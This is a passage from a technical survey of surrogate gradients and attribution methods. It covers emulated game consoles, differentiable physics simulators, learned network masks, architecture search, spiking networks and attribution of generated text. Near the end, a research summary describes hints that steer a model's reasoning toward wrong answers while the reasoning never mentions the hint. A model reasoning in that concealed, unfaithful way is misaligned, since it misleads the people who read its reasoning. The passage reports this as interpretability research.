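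For a branch, the soft address differs from the hard one by δ/(1 + e^α), where δ is the length of the jump in bytes and α is the sharpness. This error must stay below one half, so the jump must be shorter than (1 + e^α)/2 bytes. The limit is 75 bytes at a sharpness of 5 and 202 bytes at 6. The processor's branches never jump more than 128 bytes, so a sharpness of 6 is always enough. For a read, the error is largest when a byte of 0 sits between two bytes of 255, or the reverse. It is then about 0.40 at a temperature of 0.14 and 0.65 at 0.15.

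Maier and colleagues ran Space Invaders for 3,000 instructions and recorded where the soft run first differed from the exact one:

| Sharpness | Temperature | First difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | instruction 7 |
| 3 | 0.14 | instruction 879 |
| 5 | 0.14 | instruction 1,216 |
| 6 | 0.14 | none |
| 6 | 0.15 | instruction 803 |
| 6 | 0.18 | instruction 2 |

The results match the calculation. A sharpness of 6 with a temperature of 0.14 was also exact for 6,000 instructions of Pong and Breakout.

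Differences can also appear much later. At a sharpness of 20 and a temperature of 0.1444, the soft game matched the real one for about 40 seconds before a single memory read rounded the wrong way. By then, neighbouring bytes in memory differed more than before. Comparing soft and hard outputs is therefore reliable only if the comparison covers at least as long a run as the one being explained.

A difference can also be hard to spot. With settings just outside the safe range, the game looked normal except for a missing column of invaders. An exact run provides little information about the gradient, because rounding hides errors of up to half a unit in each rounded value.

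### A bouncing ball

Simulated collisions are far simpler than a console, and for some of them one can work out the correct derivatives by hand. Zhong, Han and Brikis (2022), in *Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts*, compared such derivatives with the output of several simulators.

In the first test, a ball starts at a height of 1, moves down at a speed of 2 without gravity and bounces off the ground without losing speed. A ball that starts slightly higher reaches the ground later and has less time to rise, so after one second it is lower by the same amount. The derivative of its final height with respect to its starting height is therefore −1. The derivative with respect to starting velocity is also −1.

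| How the simulator handles the bounce | Starting height | Starting velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses the velocity at the exact moment of impact | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Reverses the velocity at a time step | +1.00 | −0.10 |
| Springy surface, in the simulator Warp | −1.57 | −1.22 |
| Springy surface, in the simulator Brax | +1.00 | −0.10 |

Starting height and velocity matter equally to the final height, and both derivatives are negative. An attribution from the second row would instead show starting height raising the final height and mattering ten times as much as velocity. Another method, which moves the ball back to the surface whenever it sinks in, gave a derivative of about 0 for starting height because that correction erases any small difference in where the ball began.

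The +1 is another case of the missing boundary term. The simulator advances in steps of 1/480 of a second, so the ball moves 1/240 per step. Raising the start by less than that usually leaves the bounce at the same time step and shifts the whole path up, which gives a derivative of +1. Each time the start has risen by 1/240, the bounce moves one step later and the final height drops by 2/240. These drops add up to −2 per unit of starting height, so the overall slope is +1 − 2 = −1. Shorter time steps make the drops smaller but more frequent, so their total is the same and the gradient between them is still +1. The 2020 simulator DiffTaichi fixes this by calculating the exact moment of impact, which removes the drops and gives a gradient of −1.

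In the second test, the simulators adjusted a ball's starting velocity until it hit a target. All of them succeeded, even though their initial gradients differed in sign. Some increased the horizontal velocity from 5 to about 10, so that the ball bounced off both the ground and a wall. Others reversed it to about −2.5, so that the ball bounced only off the ground. Here too, success at the task doesn't show which gradient is correct.

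### Dividing the credit between two balls

The third test has one ball strike another, with a loss that measures how far the second ball ends from a target, plus a small cost for force. Zhong and colleagues derived how the loss depends on each ball's starting position. None of the simulators matched:

| Simulation method | First ball | Second ball | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct derivative | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.72 |
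| Nimble, a simulator that uses the exact moment of impact | −0.55 | −0.18 | −0.73 |
| Direct change of velocity, exact moment of impact | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Direct change of velocity at a time step | 0.00 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Springy surface, Warp | +0.95 | −1.70 | −0.75 |
| Moving the balls apart, Brax | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.72 |

The sums nearly agree because shifting both balls by the same amount only moves the whole scene, however the simulator handles the collision. The division between the balls depends entirely on the collision, and the methods' results range from attributing everything to the first ball to attributing everything to the second. Anyone who checked only the total would accept all of them. The method that moves the balls apart comes closest here but was among the worst in the bouncing test, so a good result on one known system may not hold even for a similar one.

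Several of these simulators still produced nearly optimal learned controls, and Zhong and colleagues left the reason an open question. *Improving Gradient Computation for Differentiable Physics Simulation with Contacts* (Zhong, Han and Dey, 2023) traced the wrong gradients to the direction of the impact. The ground always pushes straight up, but when two moving objects collide, the direction of the push depends on both their positions. Correcting for this made the learned controls match the analytical solution.

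### When the gradient looks certain

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares averaged simulator gradients with the score-function estimator for collisions where the controls include random noise.

When the boundary term is missing, every sampled gradient can be zero. The measured variance is then zero too, which makes the wrong answer look certain. Many simulators replace jumps with steep slopes, which makes the average gradient correct in principle, but an estimate from a limited number of runs is often wrong. If a gradient is 1,000 in one run out of 1,000 and 0 otherwise, its average is 1, but 100 runs will all return 0 about 90% of the time. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

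In one example, a ball strikes a pivoting bar, and the aim is to transfer as much rotation as possible. The simulator gradient points towards striking further along the bar, even where going slightly further would miss it, and following that gradient took the ball past the end. The score-function estimate accounted for the misses, and following it kept the ball short of the end.

Suh and colleagues blend the two estimates and reduce the weight of the simulator gradient when it differs too much from the score-function one. The size of that difference is also useful for an attribution, because a large difference suggests that a jump is nearby. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) found in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* that this method needs tuning for each task and many samples, because the score-function estimate is noisy.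 On robot-control tasks, they got strong results by weighting the two estimates by the inverse of their variance at each step, without trying to detect jumps. This may be good for training, but on a pure threshold it would put all the weight on the simulator gradient, which has zero variance but is wrong.

### Hard contacts and near misses

Before making SoftJAX, Paulus, Geist and colleagues studied MuJoCo, a widely used robot simulator that treats contacts as very stiff springs. In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025), they threw simulated objects onto a surface and compared MuJoCo's gradients with finite differences. With stiff contacts and the default time step of 0.002 seconds, the gradients varied wildly and often disagreed with the finite differences. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which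 the variance of the gradient across contacts grows as contacts become stiffer and more realistic.

Shorter time steps fix the gradient when contact is modeled as a spring, though not when it is modeled as an instant reversal. The spring force changes smoothly during contact, so a simulator that takes enough steps within it will follow both the motion and its derivative. Paulus and colleagues had the simulator shorten its steps only where the motion changed quickly. In a test with a bouncing cube, this cut the gradient error by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time. They also had to smooth some yes-or-no tests in the collision-detection code. After both changes, the gradients nearly matched finite differences.

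Their second change deliberately makes the gradient differ from the true one. If the white ball misses the black one in a billiard shot, a tiny change in the force still produces a miss, so the derivative of the black ball's final position is correctly zero. To give a learning robot a nonzero gradient, Paulus and colleagues added artificial forces between objects that are close but not touching, and used a straight-through line to keep those forces out of the forward pass.

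The artificial forces let a simulated pair of arms learn to deflect a ball with a racket and catch it, starting from a position in which the ball missed both hands. The gradient method couldn't solve the task without them. Read as an attribution, though, the nonzero score would wrongly imply that the shot influenced the black ball. The score estimates what a hit would do, and the user decides how near a miss must be to count by setting the distance over which the forces act.

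The estimate can also have the wrong sign. Paulus and colleagues report that the method does poorly at grasping. When the object is at a distance, the artificial forces from all parts of the hand combine to push it away. The gradient reflects the possibility of the fingers closing around the object only once the object is inside the hand.

Paulus and colleagues find that finite differences work well for fewer than about ten parameters. In the billiard example, we can measure the effect of a hit by rerunning the shot with a force that produces one.

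## Checking attributions by intervening on trained networks

The checks from the previous section need a wiring diagram, which nobody has for a trained network. Anyone who has the network can still test the agreement condition by scoring every part with the surrogate gradient, switching parts fully off in the original network, and comparing the actual result with the one predicted from the scores.

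Suppose the output is 10, and an attribution gives part A a score of 4 and part B a score of 3:

| Removed | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6.2 |
| B | 7 | 9.8 |
| A and B | 3 | 2 |

With a tolerance of 0.5, the attribution satisfies the agreement condition for removing A but not for the other two interventions. In this example, A can replace most of B's contribution when B is missing, and a gradient computed with both parts present doesn't capture that.

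Most of the networks in this section are smooth, so their ordinary gradients are exact. The discrete operation is the intervention, because each part of the network is either kept or removed. Researchers need a surrogate gradient when they replace that choice with a number between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent can search over it.

### Masks learned by gradient descent

Removing a part of a network means replacing its value with another, such as zero, an average, or the value it had on a different input. The last is called an interchange intervention. For example, suppose a language model completes "3 + 4 =" with 7 and "3 + 5 =" with 8. We can run the first prompt, replace one part's value with its value from the second prompt, and measure how much the probability of 7 falls relative to that of 8.

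With thousands of parts, there are far too many combinations to try. A mask makes the search differentiable by giving each part a number z between 0 and 1:

value used = z · (own value) + (1 − z) · (replacement value)

The network uses the part as normal when z = 1 and the replacement when z = 0. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to preserve the network's original answer, while a penalty on the number of open masks pushes unneeded ones towards 0.

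A sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so a plain sigmoid mask never fully removes anything. The hard-concrete distribution, which Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2018, fixes this by stretching the soft switch from the section on relaxations and cutting off the ends. In the version that Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe in *Matryoshka Attribution*, a part with learned score a gets the mask

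x = sigmoid((1/β) · log(u/(1 − u)) + a)

z = 1.2x − 0.1, limited to the range from 0 to 1

where u is a uniform random number and β is a temperature. With β = 1 and a = 0, x is simply u, so the mask is exactly 0 in one draw out of 12, exactly 1 in another, and partly open in the other ten. Raising a to 2 makes it exactly 1 in about 40% of draws and exactly 0 in about 1%. The probability that a mask is open at all changes smoothly with a, so the penalty on the number of open masks has an ordinary derivative.

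When a draw lands on exactly 0 or 1, the mask's derivative with respect to *a* is zero because of the cut-off. Gradient descent therefore gets information about a part's effect on the task only from draws in which the part was partly open, with a mask value between 0 and 1.

### What a half-open mask can do

Gradient descent can move a mask to a state between off and on that no real intervention produces. In the running example, if the output is used as the loss, a soft switch would settle at 0.45, where the loss is 0.

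Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, provide measurements from a small language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into 38,912 simple pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use, and trained a second network to estimate how important each piece is for each word of a text. An average of 205 pieces mattered at any one position. They then measured the model's prediction loss with the other pieces wholly or partly removed:

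| Masks | Loss | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| Random, between each piece's importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss. On average, a random mask leaves an unimportant piece about half on, while a rounded mask removes it, so the random masks are an easier test. Reporting only the random-mask result would overstate how well the chosen pieces account for the model.

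Random masks can also miss harmful combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues used gradient ascent to find the partial removals that changed the model's predictions most. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 25 after 160. They describe their decomposition as "clearly not at all robust" to the longer search, though they don't think a good decomposition should withstand every possible attack.

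### Matryoshka Attribution

Most learned masks select a single set of parts, whose size depends on the strength of the penalty, so finding both the best 10 parts and the best 100 requires training twice. Arora and colleagues instead learn one score per part, so that the highest-scoring parts form a good set at every size and each larger set contains the smaller ones.

At each training step, the method picks a random budget k, the number of parts to keep. It then gives each part the mask

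z = sigmoid(score + c)

where the program chooses the shift c so that the masks add up to k. If three parts have scores of 2, 0 and −1, a budget of 1 gives masks of 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, and a budget of 2 gives 0.93, 0.65 and 0.41. The method runs the network with these half-open masks, measures how well it keeps the original answer, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. It needs no penalty, because the budget already limits how much stays open.

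The scores all start equal, so every mask has the same value, k divided by the number of parts. Random budgets therefore sample points along the straight line from a fully replaced network to an intact one, the path that integrated gradients follows. Arora and colleagues prove that the first update, averaged over budgets, is a form of integrated gradients that gives the middle of the path the most weight. In later updates the masks are no longer equal, so the method measures each part while the less useful parts are mostly replaced.

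The test uses only hard masks. It keeps the top-scoring fraction of parts, from 0.1% to 100%, replaces the rest completely, and measures

faithfulness = (preference with k parts kept − preference with none kept) / (preference with all kept − preference with none kept)

where "preference" is how much more strongly the model favors the original answer over the alternative. The main score is the area under this curve as the fraction rises from 0 to 1. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which pairs four language models with tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, Matryoshka Attribution ranks first on the secret test set, with an average of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. In that test the parts are connections between components, such as the link from one attention head to a later layer.

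### Hard masks and Gumbel noise in training

The soft masks used in training could have exploited half-open states, so Arora and colleagues also tried training with hard ones. A hard mask needs a straight-through estimator, and with the identity version the gradient has a very simple form. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to a part's score is the product of three factors:

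1. the slope of the loss with respect to the value used
2. the change in that value per unit of mask, which is the part's own value minus the replacement
3. the change in the mask per unit of score, which the identity estimator sets to 1

A part's input-times-gradient score is the difference between its own value and its replacement, multiplied by the slope of the loss. If the part's own value is 3, the replacement is 1 and the slope is −0.4, the product is −0.8, and gradient descent raises the part's learned score by 0.8 times the learning rate. Training with the identity estimator therefore adds up input-times-gradient scores computed while different sets of parts are switched off. Each of these scores still uses a local slope to estimate the effect of removing the part completely, which is the same substitution that gives the straight-through estimator the wrong sign in the running example.

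The soft mask's gradient takes each part's input-times-gradient score and subtracts a weighted average of all the parts' scores, so a part gains only if it helps more than average. It then multiplies the result by the sigmoid's slope, which concentrates updates on parts near the boundary between kept and removed.

On the benchmark's validation data, the average scores were:

| Training method | Components | Connections |
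|---|---|---|
| Soft mask in both passes | 2.06 | 6.59 |
| Hard mask forward, soft slope backward | 1.96 | 6.88 |
| Hard mask forward with Gumbel noise, soft slope backward | 1.62 | – |
| Hard mask forward, identity backward | 1.70 | 6.73 |
| Hard mask forward with Gumbel noise, identity backward | 1.46 | – |

The paper's table lists the third average as 1.20, but the twelve results in that row average 1.62. The identity versions used plain gradient descent and the others used Adam. The optimiser explains little of the difference, since the soft mask with plain gradient descent scored 2.00 on components and 6.36 on connections.

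For whole components, such as attention heads and layers, soft masks did best. The identity estimator scored 0.25 on two of the 12 pairings of model and task, about the same as a random order. Adding Gumbel noise raised these scores to 1.45 and 1.19 but lowered most of the others. For connections, both hard versions did slightly better than the soft one, possibly because a single connection usually contributes little to what follows, so a local slope comes closer to the effect of removing it. Using the hard-concrete slope in the backward pass worked badly, averaging 0.58 on components.

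### What the benchmark score measures

A set of parts that reproduced the intact network's preference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the partly dismantled network's preference for the original answer is several times stronger than the intact network's. The method found the parts that support the answer and removed parts that work against it, so the remaining parts do not reproduce what the intact network does.

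Arora and colleagues point out this problem and also note that the area uses a linear scale, so half of it comes from sets that keep more than half of the network. A random order scores about 0.25 from that range alone. They therefore add a second measure, compactness, which records how often the original answer still beats the alternative and gives small sets more weight. For connections, Matryoshka Attribution averaged 0.83 on compactness in validation. An integrated-gradients method did better, at 0.93, although it scored only 1.56 on the main measure. Choosing small budgets more often during training nearly closed the gap.

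Replacing one component at a time and recording the change gives the correct flip effects, but ranking components by those effects scored only about 1.15, compared with 1.30 for integrated gradients. Flip effects measure what happens when one component is removed, whereas the benchmark removes many at once, and a component's effect depends on which others are present. The benchmark scores therefore can't show whether a gradient predicts single removals well.

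Matryoshka scores also don't predict the size of any effect. Adding the same number to every score leaves every mask unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter, and training sets those differences to produce a good order. The agreement condition requires a predicted change in the output, so the method can't be said to satisfy it. A user can claim that keeping the top 50 components preserves the answer, because the test checks that, but can't claim that one component mattered twice as much as another.

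### Mixing weights in architecture search

Researchers in architecture search, the automated design of networks, had an earlier reason to compare relaxed weights with the effects of actually removing operations. In DARTS, a 2019 method, each connection in a large network computes a weighted mixture of candidate operations, such as a convolution (a learned filter) or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. The weights come from a softmax and are trained by gradient descent. When the search ends, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest weight on each connection, which assumes that the weight measures the operation's importance.

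Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*. They took one connection at a time, fixed it to each operation in turn, retrained the rest of the network and measured its accuracy. In a network where the only options were skip connections and convolutions, the skip connection had the larger weight on 12 of the 14 connections, but the convolution gave better accuracy on 7 of the 14. Choosing the operation with the larger weight would therefore give the worse operation on at least five connections.

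They then chose operations by intervention. For each connection, they removed one operation at a time without retraining, kept the operation whose removal lowered accuracy most, and briefly retrained the network before going on to the next connection. The final designs had these test errors on CIFAR-10:

| Operations on offer | Largest weight | Largest loss on removal | Largest loss on removal, weights fixed as equal |
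|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 3.00% | 2.61% | 2.87% |
| Skip or convolution | 4.85% | 2.79% | 2.59% |
| Random noise or convolution | 7.20% | 2.64% | 2.58% |

In the last row, one operation ignores its input and outputs random numbers, and selecting by learned weight still picked it on some connections. Part of the improvement comes from retraining rather than better scores. With the standard set, selecting by weight with the same retraining steps gave 2.85%, so retraining accounts for a bit over a third of the gain. The last column is the strongest evidence against the weights, because a network that never learned any did about as well.

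Wang and colleagues explain why skip connections get larger weights even when training works properly. The operations in a block all estimate roughly the same quantity, and the best mixture gives more weight to the estimate with the smaller error. A skip connection passes on an estimate that earlier operations have already blended, so its error is usually smaller than that of a single convolution. If the errors are independent and their variances are 1 for the skip connection and 3 for the convolution, the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25. These weights are right for blending the two estimates, but the program uses them to select which operation to keep, and a network made mostly of skip connections has little left to blend.

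Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. The weights are often nearly tied. For example, *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) cites a connection whose three largest weights were 0.176, 0.174 and 0.170. *Learning Novel Transformer Architecture for Time-series Forecasting* (2025) reports a pilot experiment in which DARTS weights didn't reflect the final networks' performance, and it also selects operations by removal. However, *Zero-Cost Operation Scoring in Differentiable Architecture Search* (2021) points out that removal assumes an operation has the same effect in the large mixed network as in the small final one.

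Removing operations one at a time also misses how they work together. In *Shapley-NAS*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked at two neighboring connections and found the operation on each whose removal did the most damage. Removing those two together lowered accuracy by only 3.88%, and removing a different pair did the most damage. They therefore scored operations with the Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over all possible sets of the other parts. In the example at the start of this section, adding A raises the output by 7.8 when B is absent (from 2 to 9.8) and by 3.8 when B is present (from 6.2 to 10), so A's score is the average, 5.8. B's score is 2.2, and the two scores sum to 8, the full difference between the intact network and the one with neither part. Exact Shapley values need a run for every subset, so Xiao and colleagues estimate them from ten random orderings.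 These estimates tracked task performance more closely than the DARTS weights did.

Designers of new search methods still often select by weight but try to make the mixture nearly discrete first. *DASH* (2026) gradually lowers the softmax temperature during the search and then retrains the chosen network. *PEML* (2026) measures how much performance drops when the mixture becomes a single choice. The drop was 0.7 with softmax, 0.6 with Gumbel-softmax and 1.1 with a straight-through estimator. Gumbel-softmax had the smallest drop but a lower final accuracy than softmax. A small drop shows that the soft and hard networks perform similarly overall. This is necessary for trusting the weights, but it doesn't show that each weight measures its operation's importance.

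### Changing the edges of a graph

Some explanation methods use gradients only to propose an intervention, which they then carry out. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) does this for graph neural networks, which classify graphs such as molecules, with atoms as points and bonds as edges. Its method, XPlore, looks for a small change to a graph that changes its predicted class, for example from "causes mutations" to "does not cause mutations".

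XPlore keeps an adjustable number for every possible edge and includes the edge if the sigmoid of that number is at least 0.5, so the classifier always receives a graph whose edges are either present or absent. The loss pushes the prediction away from the original class and penalises changes to the graph. After each update, XPlore runs the original classifier on the new graph and records the graph only if the class has changed and no closer one has been found.

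A poor surrogate gradient can slow this search or make it miss the smallest change, but it can't produce a false claim that a change flips the class, because the explanation is an intervention that someone has already run. An attribution that lists a gradient for each edge leaves the reader to run the intervention.

De Sanctis and colleagues also removed a zero gradient that came only from how an earlier method was written. That method multiplied each entry of the graph's edge table by a mask. A missing edge has an entry of 0, so the derivative with respect to its mask is 0 whatever the classifier does, and the search could only delete edges. XPlore instead replaces the table's entries with adjustable numbers, so it can also add edges. On 18 benchmarks, it raised the share of explanations that change the class by up to 56.3% over earlier methods.

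But a graph that changes the class may not be realistic. XPlore has no knowledge of chemistry and can propose molecules that couldn't exist. In one mode, it can also change atoms' properties continuously, to values that no atom has. De Sanctis and colleagues say that their approach reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs without fully solving it.

### Scores for spiking networks

Spiking networks are an obvious place to use surrogate gradients for attribution, since people already train them that way. But Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, avoid derivatives altogether. Their method, Temporal Spike Attribution, works forward from the input. Each neuron gets a value based on when it fired:

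value at time t = sum over earlier steps t′ of e^(−γ(t − t′)) if the neuron fired at t′, and −(1/B) · e^(−γ(t − t′)) if it didn't

Here γ sets how quickly old spikes fade and B is the number of neurons in the layer. With γ = 0.5 and B = 10, a neuron that fired now and two steps ago, but not one step ago, has a value of 1 + 0.368 − 0.061 = 1.307. The method multiplies these values by the connection weights, layer by layer, and finally by the probability of each class.

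Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on an artificial task with two on-off sensors, where each of the four combinations is its own class, and on recordings from sensors in people's homes. The method picked out a small set of relevant inputs and gave similar explanations for similar inputs. Taking the absence of spikes into account improved the explanations.

Scores based on real spikes avoid the arbitrary choice of a surrogate slope, but they can still wrongly predict the effects of interventions because the formula leaves out the firing threshold. Suppose two neurons each send a signal of 1 to a third neuron, which fires at 0.8. Both get a positive score, although the third neuron still fires if either one is silenced. A surrogate gradient at least depends on how far the third neuron is from its threshold. Both kinds of score need to be checked by deleting the spikes and running the network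 again.

### When the removal itself misleads

Intervention tests also have a weakness, because a removal can violate the validity condition from the first section. If the output then changes, it may be because information is missing or because what remains is unusual.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much the method of removal matters. They tested seven language models on four English tasks, using attributions based on either gradients or attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each word. For each text, they kept the highest-scoring 20% of tokens (words or pieces of words) and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then compared how much of the original prediction survived with the result of keeping 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beat.

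For the model Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rates were:

| Attribution | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Attention looks slightly better than the gradient when tokens are deleted, but it does worse than picking tokens at random when they are replaced. In 5 of the 28 comparisons for attention, changing the removal method moved the win rate across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

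Neither method is consistently stricter. Deletion usually gave higher win rates than replacement on short texts, but replacement gave higher win rates for most models on long film reviews. Deleting 80% of a long review leaves only fragments, while replacement keeps its length. Replacement can also introduce misleading words, although Basu and Chakraborty filter out those that obviously indicate an answer.

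The random sets were essential because attributions that do worse than random can still look good without that comparison. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution did worse than random, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In some of these cases, gradient scores were highest for words such as "a" at the start of a sentence and low for words such as "gorgeous". In a separate test on the steps of models' written reasoning, an older measure gave high scores because removing almost anything damaged the output. The older measure and the win rate led to different conclusions in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those only the older measure was favorable.

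Interventions on internal parts have the same problem, but it is milder. An interchange intervention sets a part to a value it takes on another input, though the resulting combination of values may be one the network doesn't normally produce. Groups of parts can also hide each other's effects. If one part adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, while removing only one changes the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count both parts as important, and they require the output to be preserved under every combination of removals among the parts labelled unimportant. There are too many combinations to run them all, so they test random and adversarial samples.

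The evaluation method F-Fidelity trains the network on the altered inputs so that they no longer fall outside its training distribution. Basu and Chakraborty object that the results then apply to the retrained network instead of the one in use. Madsen and colleagues avoid this objection by preparing their model for the interventions before deployment, which is not possible for a network already in use.

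## Attributing text generated one token at a time

At each position, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then makes a discrete choice by drawing one token, which it adds to the input for the next position. A word in the prompt can therefore affect the answer directly, as part of the input when the model computes the answer, or indirectly, by changing the tokens generated before the answer, which are also part of that input.

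The prompt's indirect effect on the answer, through the tokens generated in between, depends on sampling each token and looking up its embedding, so ordinary backpropagation can't trace it. Most gradient attribution methods leave this effect out. They feed the finished text back into the model as fixed input and differentiate the probability of the answer.

### A three-token example

Suppose the prompt is a single word, "rain" or "sun". The model writes "wet" or "dry", then answers "yes" or "no" to whether one should take an umbrella. Let r be 1 for "rain" and 0 for "sun", and let w be 1 for "wet" and 0 for "dry". The probabilities are

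P(wet) = 0.1 + 0.8r

P(yes) = 0.2 + 0.1r + 0.6w

In one run, the prompt is "rain" and the model writes "wet" and then "yes". With the text held fixed, the derivative of P(yes) with respect to r is 0.1. But if we change the prompt to "sun" and let the model write again, the average P(yes) falls from 0.84 to 0.26, a drop of 0.58. The other 0.48 comes through the middle token, because "rain" makes "wet" more likely by 0.8 and "wet" makes "yes" more likely by 0.6. Every formula in the example is linear, so the gradient's only error is that it omits the effect through the middle token.

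In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied integrated gradients to short answers to 120 questions. Tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the attribution, the question received 25%, and most of the rest went to formatting tokens. The question's smaller share doesn't mean it mattered less than the model's own words, since the model wrote those words in response to the question. Scoring only the prompt tokens also misses the question's influence through the generated text, because that text is held fixed.

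Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, isolated the indirect route in a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They added hints favoring a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They placed its opening sentences after the same question with the hint removed, and had the model continue from there 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Since the hint was no longer in the question, it could only have influenced the answer through the copied sentences.

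One repair is to compute direct scores for every generated token and chain them. In the umbrella example, this gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58, the full effect. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) chains the scores from any attribution method, but first sets negative scores to zero and scales each token's incoming scores to sum to 1. The results are shares of credit, so "rain" would get 100% no matter how weak its effect.

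They tested the method on math problems padded with irrelevant sentences, measuring the fraction of relevant sentences that got roughly an equal share of the credit. When the direct scores came from blanking out sentences, chaining raised this fraction from 0.24 to 0.42 on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. With integrated gradients, the fraction rose from 0.55 to 0.64 on that model but fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151, on one with 8 billion.

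### Letting the model write again

Regenerating the text after each change measures both routes together but takes a lot of computation. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a model continue its reasoning 100 times from each sentence and compared the final answers with and without that sentence. The responses averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Covering every sentence of such a response takes 14,400 continuations, or around 30 million tokens if each continuation is as long as the text it replaces.

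Bogdan and colleagues also estimated direct effects by keeping the text fixed and blocking the model's attention to one sentence at a time. The rank correlation between these sentence-to-sentence effects and the regenerated results averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because the regenerated results are noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. The correlation is still too low for one method to replace the other.

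During regeneration, a model can write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues regenerate repeatedly until the idea stays out. They also found that inserting handwritten sentences into a model's reasoning usually had little effect on its decision, while sentences the model itself had produced at that point had larger and more consistent effects. The validity condition applies here too, because a model may ignore or overwrite a sentence it would never have written.

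Drawing new tokens after a change also mixes the effect of the change with chance. To see how one particular text would have differed, a program can change the prompt and reuse the random noise from the original draws. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to infer suitable noise from a finished text, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the technique to rewrite student essays for a different target score. In the umbrella example, noise that produced "wet" after "rain" produces it again after "sun" one time in nine, so P(yes) drops by 0.63 on average.

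Without the shared noise, "wet" would follow "sun" one time in ten. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that reusing noise always favors the original token in this way. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) treats a related property as an advantage, namely that the program draws the original token again if a change raises its odds relative to the others.

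### Weighting texts and mixing words

The score function includes the indirect route without rerunning the model for each prompt word. At r = 1, the derivative of the log probability is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for "wet" and −0.8/0.1 = −8 for "dry", so the average is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.3 × (−8) = 0.48

Adding the direct 0.1 gives 0.58. The method needs many sampled texts, each with a backward pass, and its estimate gets noisier as the text gets longer, as it did with the 100 coin tosses. It also handles only the generated tokens exactly. The prompt word is discrete too, but its score is still a slope with respect to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model.

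A soft program would skip the draw and feed the model a mixture, here 0.9 of the embedding for "wet" and 0.1 of the embedding for "dry". One backward pass then covers both routes. With the formulas above, it returns the correct 0.58. But if the model's response to the middle token also contains the term w(1 − w), which changes nothing for real words, the soft derivative becomes

0.1 + 0.8 × (0.6 + 1 − 2 × 0.9) = −0.06

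Training on ordinary text gives the model no examples of such mixtures, so it does not rule out a term like this. *Semi-Supervised Neural Text Generation by Joint Learning of Natural Language Generation* (2019) rejected Gumbel-softmax mixtures as input for a second network that expected real words, and used the straight-through version instead. The straight-through gradient still relies on the slope between real words, however.

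Nobody seems to have published a direct test of Gumbel-softmax or straight-through gradients as explanations of generated text. Such a test would compare the gradients with the effects of regenerating the text.

Integrated gradients has a related problem even when the generated text is fixed, because its path runs through embeddings that belong to no token. Nguyen tested it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many subnetworks and can change that choice along the path. With 200 points on the path, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 47% of that change. Freezing the choices at their values for the real text reduced the gap to 17%. Even without freezing, the scores ranked tokens better than random orderings did for 91% of the generated tokens in a deletion test, so the ranking can be useful even when the sum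 is inaccurate.

### Deleting steps from a finished text

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keep the text fixed on purpose, in order to explain the reasoning a user actually sees. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the prompt and response into units such as sentences, deletes one at a time and runs the model over what remains. It records the log probability of each later unit, averaged over its tokens, and fits a causal model in which every earlier unit adds a fixed amount:

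log probability of a unit = constant + sum of the scores of the earlier units present

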